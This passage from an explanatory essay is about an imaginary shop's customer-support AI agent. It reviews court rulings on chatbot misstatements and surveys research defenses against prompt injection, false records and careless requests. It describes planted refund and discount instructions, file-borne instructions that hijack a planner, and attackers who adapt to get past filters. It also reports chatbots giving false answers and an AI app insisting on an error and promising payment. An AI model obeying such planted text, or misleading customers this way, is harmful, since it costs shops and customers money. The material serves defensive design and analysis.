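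The shop may not know at first whether the sentence was an accident or an attack. Missing an attack is the worse error because the thief still has the password, while a false alarm wastes some hours and may upset an employee. It makes sense to investigate the sentence as a possible intrusion until the login records show otherwise, without accusing anyone.

### Who pays when nobody attacked

Intention matters most for blame, because the thief has committed a crime while the employee has made a mistake. Either way, a customer who loses money because of the agent will usually seek compensation from the company. Courts have begun to decide such claims in cases that involved no attack.

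The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, on the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within that period. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused to pay the difference.

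The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, that Air Canada was negligent in making it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that he lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, of which 650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

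Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website." It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the website against another.

The decision doesn't establish why the chatbot was wrong. An employee might have given it an outdated passage, or it might have garbled a correct one. Air Canada provided no information about how the chatbot worked. The Civil Resolution Tribunal didn't need to know the cause of the error to rule against the airline, because it found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate.

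The outcome would have been less clear if an intruder had planted the false statement. Moffatt would have lost the same amount, and his reliance on the website would have been just as reasonable. But Air Canada could have argued that it had taken reasonable care and that a skilled criminal had bypassed its safeguards. Under a rule that requires reasonable care, a third party's intention could affect the company's liability indirectly, by affecting which precautions it should have taken. An airline that let anyone edit its help pages would have a weak defense against a claim like Moffatt's.

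The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany went further when it decided a case against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments, on May 12, 2026. In response to plain questions, the chatbot on the company's website had wrongly described the two managing doctors as medical specialists. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case, has published the judgment.

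Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It also argued that the chatbot had learned only from the company's own texts, which the parties agreed contained no false claims about the doctors. The court rejected this defense, holding that the chatbot was a technical means the company used to communicate with customers and that the company had enough control over it. The court noted that Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the word "specialist."

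The court treated the false answers as Aesthetify's own misleading commercial conduct, so it didn't have to decide whether the company had been careless. It added that Aesthetify should in any case have foreseen the question and prevented the error. It also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes, reasoning that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The company has to stop making the claims and could be fined up to €250,000 for each culpable violation. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June, because the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

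DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Canadian and German decisions may be part of a trend toward holding companies "effectively" strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault, for what their chatbots tell customers. That fits the German decision better than the Canadian one, which was based on a lack of reasonable care, although the tribunal inferred that lack of care from little more than the wrong answer.

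A Munich court reached a similar result about a search engine. Vetrugno (2026) reports in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that on May 28, 2026, the court issued an interim injunction against Google, whose AI summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams. Connor (2026) explains in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the judges distinguished the summary from ordinary search results and treated it as content in its own right.

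Chinese courts have been more lenient. In a case the Hangzhou Internet Court decided in January 2026, an AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, insisted it was right, and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued. Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that the court dismissed the claim because an AI system can't make promises on its provider's behalf and because an error alone doesn't make the provider liable. Providers with good controls and clear warnings have so far won such cases in China. But the app was a general chatbot answering a question about someone else's campus, while Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a customer about to buy a ticket.

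DLA Piper found no comparable US decision as of June 2026. But a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and whether someone else shares the fault. A deliberate attack would differ from an employee's mistake on those points.

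Nobody in these cases set out to make the system fail. The court in Hamm came closest to the issue when it left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with a loaded question. It didn't have to decide because Aesthetify's chatbot had received neutral questions. A court would have to decide if a customer maneuvered a shop's agent into promising a refund and then sued when the shop refused to pay.

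## Safeguards outside the model, tested against both kinds of trigger

A shop would rather prevent a wrong refund than have a court decide who pays for it. Training makes a model less likely to obey planted text but doesn't eliminate the risk, and it does little about false data. The shop therefore also needs safeguards outside the model, which can still work after the model has made a mistake.

Three familiar cases show what each safeguard can do:

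- An injected order: the shopper returning one jacket out of three, who writes in the reason box that the shop must refund the other two.
- A false record: the entry "return received" for the $80 backpack that never came back. A thief may have forged it, or an employee may have clicked on the wrong line.
- A careless request: the customer who wants everything sent to her work email, meaning only her receipts, and may end up with a new address on her account.

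### Filters that look for hostile text

An input filter scans text before it reaches the agent and removes or flags anything that resembles an attack. It is usually a small model trained on examples of attacks. Filters are easy to add because they don't require changes to the agent.

A filter might well catch the shopper's instruction about the jackets, at least if it is crudely worded, but attackers can change their wording. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attackers who adapted to each defense defeated most of the published defenses tested.

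Filters also miss honest mistakes, which show no signs of an attack. A filter could catch the false entry or the careless request only if it had information about where the backpack is and what the customer meant.

A stricter filter also removes text that the agent needs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested defenses on 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task depended on at least one helpful instruction that the agent found along the way, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. With no defense and no attack, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks. One filter reduced this to 10% and another to zero.

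A third filter, PromptGuard2, did not reduce the agent's performance when there was no attack. Under attack, the agent completed only 21% of its tasks, because the filter discarded the whole document when it found something suspicious. Even so, 27% of attacks succeeded, compared with 38% without the filter.

These tasks are harder on filters than most work would be because the researchers placed an instruction where the agent would encounter it in every task. But customers' tickets also consist largely of instructions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) also found in *AutoDojo* that filters removed harmless text the agent needed, and that attacks succeeded more often when the user relied on a document to specify the action.

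A filter can still be useful as an alarm. If it flags several tickets from one account, the shop has a chance to investigate before an attempt succeeds.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Another approach is to assume that hostile text will reach the model and to limit what that text can do. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a consequential action. They describe six designs that follow this rule to some degree, and apply two of them to a furniture retailer's support agent.

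In the simpler of these, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. It could send a customer a link to their last order or to the page for changing a password. This would handle the careless request well, because the agent would send the customer to her account settings, where she would see that she was about to change her login address. But the agent couldn't work out whether the shop owes a refund, because it never reads the order.

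The other design removes the customer's message from the context once the model has turned it into a database query, so the model writes its reply from the query and its results. A customer who asks for a price and adds an instruction to give a large discount would therefore get the normal price.

Refunds need a more flexible safeguard. In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between a planner, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and a reader, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) adds rules on which data may go into which tool request. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL works and extends it.

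CaMeL trusts the request that the user types. The shop can't do that, because the customer may be the attacker, so its planner would have to take the task from the shop's own software. The return of the jacket would then go as follows:

1. The shop's software gives the planner a fixed task, which is to process a return for the customer who has logged in. The planner doesn't see what the customer wrote.
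2. The planner writes a short program. It fetches the return form, gets the reason for the return, looks up the order, checks the delivery date, finds out which items the warehouse has received, and refunds those items.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It passes the text in the reason box to the reader.
4. The reader must answer with one of four permitted reasons, such as "damaged" or "wrong size." The interpreter stores the answer with a tag showing that it came from the customer's text.
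5. Before the refund tool runs, a rule checks each value and its tag. The order must belong to the customer, and the amount must come from the shop's prices and the warehouse's record.
6. The interpreter refunds one jacket.

The shopper's instruction to refund the other two has no effect, because the reader can't pass it on. The shopper could still get the reader to report "damaged" for an undamaged jacket, but lying about the jacket would have had the same effect.

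The backpack's false record passes the rule because its tag shows that it came from the warehouse system, which the rule accepts. The careless request may also pass, because the reader could classify it as a change of account email and the new address comes from the verified customer.

Separation also protects against some carelessly written documents. The employee's sentence telling the agent not to check delivery dates would have no effect here, because the date check is part of the program, which help articles can't change. But if the planner took its rules from the help articles, the sentence would still lead the agent to skip the check.

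Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the retailer's internal documents a low risk, partly because the company can presumably find out which employee planted an attack. The risk of being caught may deter a dishonest employee, but it doesn't stop an agent from following an outdated article.

### How much the argument rules matter

Untrusted text can still cause harm when the planner never sees it, because the text can supply values that the planner's program uses. For example, a planted account number could end up in a legitimate payment. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that permissions leave a similar gap, because an injection can make an agent that is allowed to send email put sensitive data in a plausible message.

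*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without its rules on arguments. Without them, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. The rules blocked every attack, but the agent completed a far smaller share of its tasks.

Two other attacks got past the separation itself when the rules were off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planner wrote a program that read each instruction from the file and called the matching tool. This gave the file's author the control that the separation was supposed to prevent. A shop could make the same mistake by giving its planner a task such as "do what the ticket asks."

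### The cost in completed work, and some successors

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test with simulated email, banking, chat and travel systems, but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The SecureClaw design, which is newer and lets the agent choose each step after seeing the last result, completed 59, but a small share of attacks succeeded.

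Nikolaou and colleagues ran the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and its rules blocked 26. In the other 22, the planner's program didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. The 26 blocked tasks were all harmless, so they are the clearest measure of how much legitimate work the rules prevent.

CaMeL completed none of Li and colleagues' open-ended tasks with any of the four models in their main comparison. It writes its program before reading anything, and these tasks can't be planned that way. Developers can try to plan for more possibilities in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this for agents that operate a computer's screen. Its programs average about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo.

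Other successors claim a better balance. The LLMbda paper reports near-perfect security with no loss of completed work for a system called Randori.

CaMeLoT, the extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, matters most for careless requests. It checks the planner's whole program before any tool runs, using rules about the order of steps. For the shop, one such rule could be

AG(refund ⇒ date_checked)

where AG means "at every point on every possible path through the program." The rule states that whenever the program issues a refund, it must already have checked the delivery date. If some path breaks the rule, the software shows that path to the planner, which tries to repair the program.

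In one test, a hurried security analyst told the agent that a colleague had sounded suspicious of a workstation over the phone, and asked it to skip the approval and cut the machine off from the network. CaMeL's rules allowed the request because it came from the trusted user. CaMeLoT blocked the plan because it lacked the required steps. CaMeLoT caught all four careless requests of this kind, while CaMeL caught none.

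The comparison favors CaMeLoT because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express and used a simplified version of CaMeL. CaMeLoT ignores the conditions on a program's branches, so it can confirm that the program checks the date but not that it refuses a late refund.

### Comparing each action with a plan

A less restrictive method lets the agent work normally and compares its actions with a plan it can't influence. In Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, a separate planner sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes down the actions the request should need. When the agent tries to act, the software does one of three things:

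- If the action matches the plan exactly, it goes ahead.
- If the tool isn't in the plan at all, the software blocks the action.
- If the tool is in the plan but the values differ, another model judges whether the difference is harmless.

PlanGuard reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to zero in tests on an agent that the researchers had told to obey any command it found in a tool's results. The model that judges differences is meant to prevent false alarms. Exact matching alone blocked harmless actions 27% to 38% of the time, compared with 1.49% for the full system, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" and "lastweek."

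The test suits this method because it has 17 tools that users need and 62 that attackers want, so an attack will often need a tool that isn't in the plan. An attack on the shop would probably use the refund tool, which is in the plan for every refund request, and change only the amount or the order. The judging model would then have to decide, based partly on the agent's own explanation of its action, which the agent wrote after reading the planted text.

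PlanGuard also treats the user's request as fully trusted. If a customer demands a refund 45 days after delivery, the planner will treat a refund as expected. The planner may also misread the request about the work email as the agent did, in which case both will choose the same wrong action.

Plan-based defenses cause trouble when the agent has to learn something during the task. In *ROPE*, Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked an agent to summarize a document and email the summary to Lily, who had sent it. One such defense, DRIFT, guessed Lily's address before the agent had read her email. It then rejected the correct address because it didn't match the guess, and the summary went to the guessed address.

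*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works without a plan. It pauses the agent after each tool result and reruns the agent's next step several times without carrying out any actions. In some of these runs, it replaces the tool result with a copy that has the instructions removed. If the agent proposes an action after reading the original but not after reading the copy, the tool result probably caused it. The software then cleans the result, has the agent reconsider, and lets it continue with its task.

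No attack succeeded in the researchers' AgentDojo tests, and the agents completed 76.1% of their tasks while under attack. False alarms occurred in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, and the extra runs take time and money. A support agent, though, is often right to let a document determine its action, as when a help article sets out the steps for a damaged bottle. The cleaning also keeps facts the task needs, so "return received" would stay in the record.

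### Tracking where data came from

Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from, kept separate from the model's interpretation of the data, as with CaMeL's tags. Ma and colleagues use provenance in ROPE without fixing the agent's steps in advance. Before a task starts, a model that sees only trusted information decides which sources may supply each sensitive value. The permitted sources are the user's request, a sender the user named and the platform verified, and protected fields in the user's records. Ordinary software then checks that each value appears in full in a permitted source.

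The check applies to fields rather than whole records. In an order history, the software can trust the order number but not the product description, because a seller wrote it. To prevent the agent from turning untrusted text into a trusted record, the software also checks each value before the agent writes it. This check must be at least as strict as any that will apply when the agent uses the value later.

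On the tasks of Li and colleagues, an agent using GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of its work with ROPE and 46.7% without a defense. ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. With DRIFT, the next best of the strict defenses, the agent completed 18.3% of its work.

A refund agent would soon run into two limits of checking where a value came from. Suppose the shop owes a customer $48 on a $54 order because it doesn't refund the $6 shipping fee. The number 48 isn't in the record, so the software would reject a correct refund unless the refund tool did the subtraction itself. A value from a trusted source can also be the wrong one for the task. If a customer has two orders, planted text could still steer the agent to the wrong one, because both order numbers are in the customer's records.

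ROPE also assumes that the protected records are accurate, so it does not stop the false entry for the backpack. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separates what influenced an action from what justified it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a refund without justifying it.

Provenance helps more with finding the harm caused by false records than with preventing it. If the shop logs which article and record fields the agent relied on for each refund, it can find every refund based on the employee's sentence about delivery dates. But an intruder might edit the log, and Wang and colleagues found protections against tampering reported for few of the systems they reviewed.

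### Rules and limits in ordinary code

The safeguards so far concern how text influences the model. The shop can also check the action itself, whatever led to it. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that refunds above $50 need approval. An attack or an honest mistake can lead the agent to attempt a refund that breaks this rule, and the same line of code blocks it in either case.

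They found that ordinary software could enforce 74% of the security and safety rules in three agent benchmarks, including τ²-bench. Of those, 95% needed only simple checks, mostly of the values in a tool request. One airline rule forbids canceling a trip once the passenger has flown part of it. When that rule appeared only in the agent's instructions, an agent could still cancel such a trip, which software could have prevented by comparing two dates.

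When the enforceable rules were only in the instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents can learn from a blocked request what went wrong and try something the rules allow. This result is much better than that of strictly separating the planner from the reader, but code enforcement covers only the rules someone has thought to write down, and code can't determine whether a customer's photo shows a crack.

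For the shop, the most important rules concern identity. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest asking customers for their credentials when the agent tries to start a return, or preventing the agent from accessing anyone else's data during the session. For the second method, the shop's software would add the customer's account number to every lookup, so the model could not retrieve another customer's order. That would have stopped the refund of a stranger's sofa, and a similar check in code would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. This method doesn't stop someone who has logged in with a stolen password.

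A rule that refunds only items the warehouse has received would protect the shop from the shopper with three jackets, who would pass an identity check because the order is theirs. The rule would also catch the mistake if an agent misread the form.

To catch a false return record, the software could look for the courier's scan of the returned parcel before refunding the backpack. A thief with a warehouse login would then have to fake the courier's data as well, and an employee who clicked on the wrong line in the warehouse system would not have changed the courier's data. The check is worthless if the two sources aren't independent, for example if the courier's system copies its status from the warehouse. Customers whose parcels nobody scanned would have to wait for their refunds.

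### Limits on spending and time to undo

Some wrong refunds will satisfy every rule, so the shop also needs to limit the total refunded each day. Suppose it normally refunds about $9,000 a day and has the software stop the agent at $15,000. If an outdated article led the agent to issue 2,000 wrong refunds of $54 overnight, the software would stop it after at most 277 of them. The shop would lose at most about $15,000 instead of $108,000.

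What the limit counts matters as much as its size. A limit of two refunds per customer per month slows a thief who uses one account, but it doesn't stop the mistaken refunds caused by the outdated article, because each of the 2,000 customers gets only one. A limit on refunds that rely on the same article would catch that error much sooner, but the shop can apply it only if it records which article each refund relied on. Any limit also blocks legitimate refunds once the agent reaches it, and an attacker could use it up on purpose to shut the service down.

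Delays give people time to notice a mistake. The shop could hold refunds for a day before sending them to the payment company, so an employee who spots a bad article in the morning could cancel the night's refunds. When a customer's email address is changed, the shop could write to the old address and wait a week before sending password resets to the new one. That message would warn both the customer who only wanted her receipts at work and the victim of an impostor. But a customer who has lost access to the old mailbox would have to wait the full week, and no delay can take back data the agent has already disclosed.

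### Asking a person to confirm

Human confirmation can work well as a last check when the right person sees the right information. The customer with the work email said yes because the agent's question was as vague as her request. If the shop's code generated the question, she would see exactly what would change: "Your login and password resets will move to this address." She would then probably say no. Writing the message in code also prevents planted text from changing what the customer sees.

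The shopper would confirm a refund for three jackets, so that decision needs a rule or an employee. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, and that people annoyed by the requests may stop reading them. They cite research on mental fatigue and on privacy notices in apps, which is only indirect evidence about refunds. The README experiment by Kao and colleagues provides more direct evidence, since none of its 15 participants noticed the planted instructions.

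An employee who reviewed every refund would also find it hard to stay alert. At $54 each, $9,000 a day is about 170 refunds. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the employee would see a wrong one about every six days, after roughly a thousand correct ones. If the employee reviews only refunds over $500, there may be a few a day, and each deserves careful review.

A proper review includes checking evidence the agent didn't check. An employee who only opens the order will see the same false "return received" entry and approve the refund, unless someone checks whether the backpack is on the warehouse shelf.

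Agents that ask for confirmation also get less done. Agents in the AgentDyn tests often stopped to ask the user, so Li and colleagues told them to finish without asking. Their results therefore come from agents without this safeguard, and a product that asks before each payment might resist more of the same attacks.

### The case for less separation

Li and colleagues conclude that almost all the defenses they tested are either too weak or block too much useful work. With GPT-4o, the share of tasks completed fell from 53% to 30% with DRIFT and to 7% with Progent, a system that restricts which tools the agent may use as it works. A support agent that fails half its customers also does harm, because they may wait days for refunds the shop owes them, and the shop may give the agent wider permissions to make it useful.

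Training may also provide much of the same protection with fewer drawbacks. In the same tests, a model that Meta had trained to resist injections completed 55% of the tasks, and attacks on it succeeded 9% of the time. Li and colleagues think training could be more practical.

Newer models strengthen this argument. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which tested CaMeL on groups of cooperating agents, found that no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The paper warns that its attacks may have been too weak, and that large-scale testing with adaptive attackers has found successful attacks on every leading model. Better models also make fewer mistakes when they are not under attack. In the study by Hong and colleagues, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-bench runs with a rule violation from 52% to 20%.

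This is a good argument against separating the planner and reader for every task. An agent that only answers questions about washing instructions gains little from the separation. But refunds follow a few fixed procedures that the shop can plan in advance. The tasks in AgentDyn involve 33 tools on average and always require a change of plan, while the refund agent has six tools. A bank with hundreds of interacting rules would find it harder to plan its procedures in advance.

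The argument is much weaker against checks in ordinary code. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, these checks reduced the amount of completed work little or not at all, and breaking a rule in 20% of runs is still far too often for an agent that pays out money. A better model also can't tell that the backpack's record is false if everything it can read shows "return received." As models improve, a shop could reasonably drop the separate reader long before the check for the courier's scan.

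### Which safeguard stops which trigger

The entries below are judgments about the imaginary shop, based on how each safeguard works and on the tests.

| Safeguard | Injected order | False record | Careless request | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Sometimes; attackers can reword | No | No | Removes text the agent needs |
| Separate planner and reader, with rules on arguments | Usually, if the shop sets the task | No | Only if it skips a required step and the software checks for that | Fewer completed tasks |
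| Comparing actions with a plan | Often, unless the order is in the customer's own request | No | No | Fails when plans must change |
| Rerunning a step without the document's instructions | Often, if the order is in a document | No | No | Extra model runs |
| Provenance rules | Often; untrusted text can't supply sensitive values | No, but logs help find the damage | No | Rejects some correct values |
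| Access tied to the verified customer | Protects other customers only | Protects other customers only | Protects other customers only | Turns away people who can't log in |
| Business rules in code | Yes, if it breaks a rule | Only with a second, independent source | Yes, if it breaks a rule | Someone must write and update them |
| Spending and rate limits | Cap the loss | Cap the loss | Cap repeated losses | Hold up honest refunds |
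| Delay before the action takes effect | Helps if someone notices | Helps if someone notices | Helps if the customer gets a clear notice | Slower service |
| Confirmation by the customer | Not if the customer wrote the order | Rarely; the customer may benefit | Yes, if the message states the effect | An extra step |
| Approval by an employee | Sometimes | Only if they check another source | Sometimes | Staff time and fatigue |
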